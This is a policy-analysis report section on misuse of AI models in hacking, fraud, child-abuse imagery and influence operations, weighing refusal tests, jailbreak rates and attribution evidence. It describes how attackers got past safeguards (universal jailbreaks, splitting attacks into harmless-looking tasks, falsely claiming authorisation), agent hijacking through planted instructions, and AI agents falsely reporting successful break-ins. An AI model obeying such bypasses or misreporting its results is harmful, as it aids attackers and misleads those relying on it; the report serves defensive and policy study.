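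Yet the same model never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each. Each task required a working exploit but included no stated plan to harm anyone. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks unless the request is openly malicious.

The nonprofit SaferAI found the same weakness. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. GLM-5.2 can therefore refuse most malicious requests in one test and none in another, depending on the requests. Analysts reading a refusal rate should check what the testers asked and whether they stated a harmful purpose.

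A high refusal rate also makes a model less useful to security professionals, who write exploits to test their own systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks people overstate the benefit to defenders, because attackers can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Later Chinese models also helped with attack tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the work in the joint test, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison needs more support than one from a neutral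 tester. The lack of refusals in Irregular's test is at least consistent with Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3.

A model's refusal rate can be misleading if testers only make direct requests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests done for the nonprofit FAR.AI on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest model in this group. The testers asked for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, which would have placed it among the safest models available, but with up to 99.4% once the testers had bypassed its safeguards.

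Closed models have similar weaknesses. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least repair every copy in use, which Moonshot cannot do.

Moonshot also reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This safeguard could be more durable than refusals, because someone who wanted the missing skill would have to train it back in. FAR.AI's percentages do not show whether it worked, because they measure how often the model gave harmful help, not how good that help was.

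### Mistakes in reading the comparisons

CAISI's 2025 evaluation included a test of agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole their users' passwords. This figure matters to businesses that want to use DeepSeek safely, but it does not measure how readily DeepSeek helps a user who is a criminal.

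GLM-5.2's results show that a model can resist hijacking without refusing misuse. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried ever succeeded against it, yet it complied with every exploit-development task.

Another common mistake is to assume that CAISI tested American models as the public gets them. It did so for refusals but not for abilities. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, every model kept its trained refusals throughout, and the difference lay in the host's safeguards, such as filters:

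| | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | Host's safeguards off | No host's safeguards added |
| Refusal tests | Host's safeguards on | No host's safeguards added |

Switching safeguards off in ability tests makes sense because a model that refuses a task gets no score for it, as SaferAI's unfinished test of Opus 4.7 shows. But the leading models' 28.5 steps and 20 code executions were also measured with safeguards off, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from those models. Kimi K3's scores are closer to what an offender could use. A less capable open model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than the American models that lead in ability.

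The refusal tests compare a complete American product with a bare Chinese model. This is the right comparison if the offender runs a private copy. It may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own service, which could have filters that CAISI never tested.

The refusal rate is of little use for judging the risk from a private copy, though, because an offender can remove the trained refusals that CAISI left in place. CAISI therefore describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. The rate still matters for people who use a hosted service and for those who lack the skill to modify a model or find a modified one. An analyst assessing the risk from a competent group with its own servers should assume that the model will refuse nothing and consider only its ability.

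### CAISI's commercial stake

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and it tests American companies' foreign competitors. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI evaluated prices and popularity as well as security, and found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. A critic can reasonably ask whether the evaluation was meant to assess safety or to promote American AI.

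Such a bias could lead CAISI to exaggerate how unsafe Chinese models are, to put buyers off, or to understate how capable they are, to make American models look better. Understating their capabilities would be worse for judging misuse, because it would leave defenders unprepared.

Other testers' findings on ability largely support CAISI's. In separate tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks. The Japanese institute's score for GLM-5.2 is almost identical to CAISI's, and the institute ranked GLM-5.3 above the American model Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's own score for GLM-5.3 was higher than the 8.70 points that Z.ai published, though taking the best of three attempts would account for some of the difference. On refusals, SaferAI and Irregular both found, as CAISI did, that GLM models help with attack tasks.

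These checks are not fully independent. UK AISI works with CAISI, and the Japanese institute used the same benchmark, so a fault in ExploitBench would affect them both. Some of CAISI's other benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, partly because of the results on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, on which GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap was smaller on a public coding benchmark, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. CAISI has a sound reason to keep benchmarks private, since no model can have memorised the answers, but other governments must take the results on trust.

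They can repeat the public tests themselves at little cost. The Japanese institute put the usage fees for running GLM-5.3 through all 41 ExploitBench tasks at $679, and the run took about 74 hours.

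## Finding out which models hackers used

Tests can show only what a model would do for an attacker. To find out which models attackers actually use, investigators examine files on servers that attackers left exposed, AI companies' logs, seized devices and traces in malware, but they often can't tell. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream worked out how the attackers had built their tool and what it did, but not which model it ran on.

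### What each kind of evidence can prove

Researchers tend to learn the most from exposed servers. Attackers sometimes leave a working directory open to the internet, where researchers find prompts, settings and the model's replies. Even then, the model can be hard to identify, because the program carrying out a task and the model doing the reasoning can come from different companies. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes a server used in attacks on government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. The hackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, while DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning. Hunt.io calls this a split between two models, but DeepSeek may have been the only one, because Claude Code can run on other companies' models. In that case, Anthropic would have received few or none of the requests.

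*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (Hunt.io, 2026) describes a separate campaign in which the operator's software could switch between Claude, Qwen (Alibaba's model) and DeepSeek without any change to the task. Some requests went through the operator's private relays, so the model name in a settings file does not prove which model answered. The AI's reports of success were also unreliable. It claimed one break-in without support, and the software kept assigning work based on that claim even after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. Investigators should look for stolen data or confirmation from the victim before they count such a claim as a successful attack.

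An AI company's logs are the best evidence of which model answered a request, but much weaker evidence of who sent it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used relay software to pool many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) warns of a similar grey market, in which Chinese developers use proxies called "transfer stations" to make their requests harder to trace.

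Hackers also take over other people's access to AI models. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who used a copy of Claude's agent that had belonged to a software developer, so account records alone might have pointed to the wrong person. Researchers could study this attacker because he had put his AI agents on somebody else's server. The owner noticed, downloaded the whole working directory, including the prompts and the models' reasoning, and passed it on.

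When an attacker runs a model privately, no AI company can see it, but police could identify the model from the attacker's computer if they seized it. The weights might still be on the disk, perhaps with a history of prompts. But in cross-border cases, police often can't reach the computer. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of QScan and QTRouter, hacking platforms that a contractor group had built. According to Lee, the group worked for a company whose clients included China's security ministry and army. Seizing a domain can cut off a service, but it does not give police the operators' computers.

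Malware sometimes contains the name of the model it uses. PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones, sends a description of the victim's screen to Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite and follows the model's instructions on where to tap, so it needs the model's name and address to work. It is harder to tell which model wrote a piece of code beforehand, because the code's style can suggest that AI wrote it but is poor evidence of which AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group has "high confidence" that criminals used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, because their script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It does not believe they used Gemini, and it does not name another model.

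### The Zhuhai campaign

Unit 42 could reconstruct the Zhuhai campaign because the attacker's AI agent exposed it. The operator, a self-described security researcher, ran an open-source agent called Hermes Agent on a DeepSeek model and sent it instructions through Telegram. In response to one instruction, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone on the internet could then read the operator's settings, access keys, target lists and session logs.

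According to the log of one session in May 2026, the agent received its task and began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations. One seemed vulnerable, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow was not worth more effort, compared ten families of products and searched for published attack code. It then chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which many more organisations use.

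| Stage | n8n systems |
|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet worldwide | 647,017 |
| Of those, in China | 25,209 |
| Sampled by the agent | about 100 |
| Probed to find the version | about 40 |
| Running a vulnerable version | 3 |
| Compromised | 0 |

None of the three vulnerable systems had the settings the attack needed. The agent scanned the remaining systems in its sample and found no opening either. The recovered log ends there.

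The confirmed damage came from attacks that the operator carried out manually, with ordinary scripts. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix remote-access product and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a data-analysis tool. Unit 42 also found manual attacks on nine web servers and three VPN gateways but did not confirm that they succeeded. The total damage may be greater, because the operator deleted a list of other systems attacked in batches.

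The agent chose its Chinese targets indiscriminately, while the operator returned to the Malaysian government body over several days and used proxies to hide the source of the attack. Unit 42 confirmed victims in three countries. The operator therefore threatens the Chinese authorities as well as foreign ones, which could give Beijing its own reason to investigate.

Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding, because targets with weaker settings would have let it in. The small sample makes this plausible. If an attacker tries 100 randomly chosen systems and gets into none, the share open to the attack could still be as high as 3%, or about 750 of the n8n systems in China. This is only a rough guide, since the agent's sample may not have been random. Unit 42's estimate that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual work in minutes is less convincing, because hackers already use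 scripts to find and check targets, as this operator did in the manual attacks.

It is also a little uncertain how autonomous the attack was. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task, but there may have been some. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such attacks, so it stands to gain if they seem serious.

#### Errors in later accounts

Some later accounts presented the case as a Chinese model attacking while American models refused. The clearest example is Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026). Unit 42's figure of more than 460 targets includes both the agent's attempts and the operator's manual ones, and Unit 42 does not give separate counts. OECD's AI-generated summary, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), wrongly says the AI compromised systems autonomously.

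There is no evidence that Claude refused anything either. The recovered Claude Code history contains ten entries: connection tests, checks on the model and a request to install software. The operator had given OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, full access to the folders used for developing attacks, but Unit 42 found no Codex chat logs and could not verify what the operator did with it. The evidence of refusals comes from OpenAI, which told Unit 42 about the refused requests and the account, which it had disabled after repeated attempts and before Unit 42 contacted it.

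Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, is more careful about the results, noting that the campaign had limited impact. But the article seems to describe Hermes Agent as one of DeepSeek's models, when it is a separate program that can connect to a model. The distinction matters for stopping such attacks because blocking DeepSeek's service would leave the agent program intact, and the operator had already set up four other Chinese models.

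### State-linked hackers

The Zhuhai operator was one person with no reported link to a government. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, found that the Chinese state-affiliated groups it studied more than doubled their number of attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story from August 2026. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government who used DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

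The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not have caused all of it. The groups could have received more staff or more orders, or TeamT5 could have become better at detecting them. The story does not give the underlying numbers or say how many attacks succeeded. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, so the figure is better evidence about AI in general than about DeepSeek.

Some Chinese hackers have also used American models. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company, then used Claude Code to move through its systems after posing as an engineer who was testing security. Another Taiwanese firm, CyCraft, discovered thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sells hacking tools. Its staff had asked ChatGPT to help decrypt messages stolen from an employee of a Western think tank. At least four hacking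 groups were customers of the start-up.

Hackers also used a closed American model, Claude, in one of the most successful AI-run campaigns on record. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless separately, and gave them to several copies of Claude.

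Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also falsely reported obtaining working passwords and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

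The logs give Anthropic strong evidence of what Claude did, but the report does not name the victims or reproduce the logs, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account. The two cases also don't show that Claude is better at hacking than the DeepSeek model. Claude got into several organisations and the Zhuhai agent got into none, but a well-funded state team with custom software ran the Claude campaign, while the recovered DeepSeek log covers one session by an individual.

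Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 that state-sponsored and criminal hackers were both still using commercial models. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code. Most malicious users, however, used the models for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. Google drew on its Gemini records, investigations of break-ins and wider research, so it has a broader view than a company that can see only its own accounts. It still knows far more about misuse of Gemini than of rival models.

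### What the public record leaves out

Closed models appear often in the public record partly because their developers look for misuse and publish what they find. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted up to August 2026. CyberScoop mentions a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed exploits. No company can compile a similar record of misuse by people who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

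An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose hackers run 100 operations with closed models and 100 with private copies. AI companies detect and publish 20 of the operations with closed models. Hackers' mistakes, such as leaving a server exposed, reveal another 2 in each group. The public record then contains 22 operations with closed models and 2 with private copies, a ratio of 11 to 1, although hackers used both equally. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so analysts cannot correct the published counts.

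Even the counts of closed-model misuse are hard to interpret, because one person can hold many accounts and several people can share one. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that only one case in Anthropic's latest report, a case of distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Better safeguards might explain this, but so might restricted access or misuse that Anthropic missed.

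An open-weight model leaves logs when a company hosts it. In the Zhuhai case, DeepSeek received the agent's requests and could in principle have noticed them and closed the account. But Lee points out that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, do not report criminal misuse of their models. DeepSeek did not respond when Bloomberg asked about TeamT5's findings. So in some attacks with open-weight models, a company has evidence that foreign investigators cannot obtain.

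Evidence from attackers' own machines does not depend on AI companies, but it has other biases. It overrepresents careless attackers. Cisco Talos collected prompt logs that cloud-based tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on the user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in this collection used mostly closed models. This is evidence that closed models are popular with some hackers, but a search for files left by cloud tools tends to find people who use those tools. TeamT5 has a different bias because it concentrates on Chinese groups, which may be more likely than others to choose Chinese models.

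### Do attackers prefer less guarded models?

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards against hacking. He says Western models are "highly sought-after", but their safeguards take more effort to bypass. Unit 42 thinks the Zhuhai operator probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. OpenAI's refusals make that explanation more likely, but without the missing Codex logs, nobody can say whether the operator switched after a refusal or had already settled on DeepSeek.

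A hacker in China might choose DeepSeek for other reasons. It is cheap to run and easy to customise, and Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services. The Zhuhai operator also maintained a service that used DeepSeek to sort news of software flaws, and so may have chosen it partly because it was familiar. To tell these motives apart, investigators would need dated logs from several models showing that the same person was refused by one and then took the same task to another. Researchers could also compare hackers in countries where Chinese and American models cost about the same and are equally easy to obtain.

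Hackers' use of closed models suggests that they don't simply choose the models with the weakest safeguards. They pool accounts and steal access to reach closed models, presumably because these models are better or more convenient. The safeguards on closed models are also often easy to get around, which gives hackers less reason to settle for a weaker model. Axios reports that when models refused, hackers often changed the outcome just by claiming to have permission for the work. Slime22 and the group that Anthropic caught told similar lies.

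The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring, which is a separate motive from avoiding refusals. Evidence of this motive would be especially hard to find because attackers who succeed in avoiding monitoring would leave no provider logs. The second campaign Hunt.io reported suggests that some operators may not need to choose a model, since their software can use whichever one is available.

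The evidence therefore indicates that weak safeguards are one reason some Chinese hackers use DeepSeek. It does not show what share of attacks use less guarded models, or whether stricter safeguards on American models have moved many attackers to Chinese ones. The strongest open models may not be the most widely misused. When Bloomberg's story appeared, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which its researchers believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

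## Finding AI in fraud, sexual-image abuse and influence campaigns

Scammers, propagandists and people who make sexual images of children leave more public evidence than hackers do. Investigators can download the software that scam compounds buy, count the abuse images posted online and read the articles on fake news sites. They can often tell from this evidence at which layer governance failed, even when they cannot identify the exact AI model.

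### Software for scam compounds

C4ADS and the Associated Press reporter Erika Kinetz interviewed scammers in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines to find out which AI tools they use. Di Girolamo then examined two sets of tools these scammers used, KT Smart Translation and the 007TG suite, and published the results in February 2026. C4ADS traced the sellers through company registries, domain registrations, archived web pages and Telegram channels. It also downloaded KT Smart Translation and CloudSeven, unpacked the file that holds each program's user-facing code, and searched it for connections to AI models.

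KT Smart Translation lets a scammer log in to accounts on 14 platforms and chat with several victims at once. It translates more than 100 languages using Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and South Korea's Papago. Supervisors can have the chat logs translated into Chinese, so a compound can employ people who share no language with their victims or their bosses. Besides its role-play chatbot, the program has a web-search bot and a Gemini chatbot, so a scammer posing as an engineer, for example, can look up a technical answer without leaving the conversation.

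SCRM Champion, part of the 007TG suite, brings messages from 15 platforms into one window, drafts replies, and treats victims as sales leads. In 2024 someone apparently connected with 007TG advertised for a freelance engineer to build it. The advertiser wanted users to be able to check whether someone else in the same network had already contacted a target, and to share lists of targets. Scammers could use these features to pass victims to one another.

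CloudSeven, the program for monitoring workers' screens, has the widest choice of AI. Its code contains connections to more than 20 American, French and Chinese models and model providers, including OpenAI, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. A customer who lost access to one could switch to another.

The evidence about which models these tools used is uneven. SCRM Champion's documentation lists OpenAI's interface, but the tool's code is encrypted, so C4ADS could not tell which OpenAI models it used or whether it used others. C4ADS identified GPT-4 in KT Smart Translation by asking the chatbot what it ran on, which is weak evidence because chatbots sometimes misidentify themselves. Claude appears only in CloudSeven's code, which shows that the product could call Claude but not that anyone used it. C4ADS could not determine which models, if any, the screen-monitoring component used.

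The reseller was the weak layer in all three products. OpenAI prohibits the use of its models for scams, but a request to translate "I had dinner with my daughter" is harmless in itself and gives no grounds for refusal. The reseller can see more of what its customers are doing, because it designs and advertises the features and takes the payments. But if it is deliberately selling to scammers, it won't want to stop them. Stricter refusals would therefore achieve little here. Identity checks on resellers could achieve more, though the reseller behind a product like CloudSeven could switch to a less careful supplier.

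Alibaba Cloud also gave one of these sellers some respectability. In Kuala Lumpur in 2024, it signed a memorandum of understanding with HiSeven, the Singapore company that probably ran 007TG, and its online marketplace listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven. A listing on a large marketplace is therefore poor evidence that anyone has vetted the product, though none of this is evidence that Alibaba knew who the customers were.

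AI companies can detect scammers more easily when the scammers are direct customers. OpenAI banned the Cambodian network behind the fake Indonesian dating agency. The network used ordinary ChatGPT accounts and one account for connecting software to OpenAI's models. An automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers took over later. The scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. In isolated cases, users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A company that saw only translation requests from a reseller would miss most of this evidence.

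OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. That estimate relies mainly on what the scammers typed, and OpenAI could not verify their figures. There is no good measure of AI's overall contribution to fraud. According to Di Girolamo, reported fraud losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024, but those totals cover all fraud, with or without AI.

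Prosecutors in the United States and Britain can charge scammers under existing fraud laws, but Di Girolamo considers the liability of the people who make their tools unclear. 007TG and HiSeven shut down in December 2025, near the end of the C4ADS investigation. 007TG blamed hackers. C4ADS could not establish the reason but thinks police attention may have played a part.

### Live face swapping

A cautious victim may ask for a video call before sending money. Haotian AI, a Chinese-language program marketed to scammers, can swap the caller's face for someone else's during the call. For *‘HELLO BOSS’*, 404 Media obtained a copy and tested it on Microsoft Teams, using a gaming laptop. The reporter saw his own face, including the stubble and the bags under his eyes, on another man. The illusion held when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

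People often recommend exposing a deepfake by asking the caller to touch or cover their face, but that check failed against this product. The journalists tested the program with a willing colleague's face, so the demonstration does not show how well it works with a few stolen photographs or a poor connection.

Payments give some idea of the scale. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, examined four wallets linked to Haotian and found that they had received at least $3.9 million in recent years, according to Briefly's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams*. At the reported top price of $4,980 a year, this would pay for about 780 annual subscriptions:

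$3,900,000 ÷ $4,980 ≈ 783

The number of customers could be higher if some bought cheaper plans or paid into other wallets, or lower if some renewed. It also does not equal the number of scammers, since several workers in a compound could share one subscription.

Almost half of the payments for Haotian had ties to a scam marketplace under US sanctions, and some came from wallets linked to alleged fraud. These payment records are better evidence of who buys Haotian than its advertising is, although a tie to the marketplace does not prove that a particular buyer committed fraud.

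The seller is again the weak layer, but Haotian may be harder to cut off than KT. KT depends on AI companies that can close its accounts. If Haotian runs on the buyer's laptop, as the test suggests, no outside AI company can stop a copy already sold. Investigators would have to target the seller's payments, advertising or updates.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, is one of the few in the world authorised to search for child sexual abuse material as well as act on reports. In the first half of 2026 it identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The monthly rate was 2.8 times the average for 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Some of the children were under two, according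 to the foundation's announcement, *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

These figures seem to cover only still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

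The totals are a rough guide to the trend. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), the foundation reports that AI-generated material rose by 14% in 2025. If it counted the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500 while the number of videos rose sharply. The jump in images in 2026 came after that fall. These swings may partly reflect which forums and websites the analysts searched.

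The true number is almost certainly higher. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they may count the most realistic images as photographs. The foundation also cannot see what people make on their own computers or share through encrypted services.

Reports from victims give a partial check on the foundation's totals. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been edited without AI. A study of 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol found that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children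 into sexual deepfakes within a year. These figures suggest that the foundation's totals capture a very small part of the problem.

#### The role of downloadable models

The Internet Watch Foundation describes open-source models as offenders' "tool of choice", consistent with Casper and colleagues' findings. Offenders often adapt these models with small add-on files that steer them towards a particular subject. An ordinary home computer can produce and run these files, and their small size makes them easy to share and hard to remove. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims.

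The forums also provide unusually direct evidence of why people choose private models. Analysts saw users warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the company might keep records and trace them. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services for this purpose. Hackers may also choose private models to avoid monitoring, but that is mostly a plausible guess.

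This evidence comes from dark-web communities whose members are careful about anonymity. Other offenders use hosted services. The foundation found abuse images on chatbot websites on the open internet, and services that generate fake nude images let people with no technical skill commit the crime. The preference for downloaded models is therefore well established for one important group, but that group's share of all offending is unknown.

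#### Gaps at several layers

Several parties share the blame for abusive AI-generated sexual images. Developers released image models that people could adapt for abuse, distributors made the models and add-ons easy to obtain, and some countries left gaps in their criminal law. A new duty on developers would not remove the models that offenders already have.

It could still improve future models. The foundation wants governments to require companies to build in safeguards before releasing models, and Britain is giving approved bodies the power to test whether models can produce illegal images. They need this permission because a test could create such an image.

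Britain has also made it an offence to adapt or distribute AI models designed to make this material, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). When the foundation compared laws in March 2026, no US federal law specifically banned such models, although 45 states had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material. A US district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, though not its production.

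The EU had no uniform criminal ban on the images. It was negotiating a directive that would also cover the models, but member states' governments wanted an exemption for personal use. The AI Act's new ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, only partly closes this gap because it is not a criminal law and may not cover bare model weights or add-on files.

These differences have already hampered police. In February 2025 Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse images, and said that the lack of national laws made the investigation exceptionally difficult. In this case, an offender could benefit from gaps in the laws of wealthy democracies, not only from weak governance in remote havens.

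### CopyCop's private models

CopyCop is a Russian covert network that runs fake news sites. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. The sites posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers, and were aimed mainly at readers in the United States, France, Canada and Germany. The network also added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the network's AI servers.

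Recorded Future concluded from several clues that CopyCop runs its own models. Some articles still contained leftover text from the model, including a statement that its knowledge cutoff was January 2023. A server linked to Dougan had a login page for a chat interface for privately hosted models. Footage from a French television interview showed a script calling Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine. Dougan had also spoken at a Moscow meeting about an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.

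Together these clues are strong evidence of private hosting, but the evidence for the exact model is weaker. Recorded Future names two modified versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, partly because they were the most popular downloads of their kind. It gives the original model's knowledge cutoff as March 2023, two months later than the date in the article, and acknowledges that the cutoff dates models give can be inexact.

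Dougan said he wanted a different model because of the political slant of Western ones. He complained that they were poor at amplifying Russian news and asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on. Improving refusals on closed models would not address this motive and might strengthen it.

Private hosting also had drawbacks. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's operators had trouble getting articles in the format they wanted, and stray remarks in the model's output helped to expose their sites. No AI company could cut off their access to the model, but the network's websites still depended on domain registrars, web hosts and social media companies, which could act against it.

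The number of websites is a poor measure of CopyCop's influence. In April 2025, Recorded Future found 35 of the network's sites aimed at Americans, but only six had published its own fabricated stories or attracted any mention on social media. The rest republished AI-rewritten news, which makes a fake newspaper look real. The damaging stories relied on deepfakes, forged documents and sympathetic influencers. Recorded Future still considers the network's impact significant because its stories often spread widely and have entered mainstream political debate.

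Another case supports the view that distribution matters more than AI writing. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, after a user generated seven posts for X from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them online. The one posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers received the most views, over 150,000, while the one posted by an account with 827 followers received the fewest, 57.

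### Repression at home and abroad

Governments can also use AI against their own residents and against critics who have left. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, including forging documents, harassing dissidents' families and filing false complaints to get dissidents' social media accounts suspended.

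In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

This case is close to the evidence of displacement that is missing for hackers, because the same person pursued the same task after a refusal. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the case does not establish that the work moved to another model. The user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operation's own computers, but nobody knows whether one of them or the staff wrote the plan.

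The refusal also gave only partial protection. ChatGPT refused to help plan the Takaichi campaign, but the user had it edit reports on similar operations. Editing these reports helps the organisation that runs the campaign, even though the task may seem harmless.

The user's reports are weak evidence on their own, since officials may exaggerate their success to impress superiors. OpenAI therefore compared them with public records. One report described a false claim that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, supported by a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported in October 2023 that such material had spread two months earlier. Another report described efforts to get X to restrict the account of a critic, Hui Bo. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted the account, though OpenAI could not confirm why.

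OpenAI also found the hashtag against Takaichi online, but little sign that anyone had noticed it. No YouTube video in the campaign had more than four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Harassment does not need a large audience, though, because a fake obituary can frighten its subject even if few other people see it.

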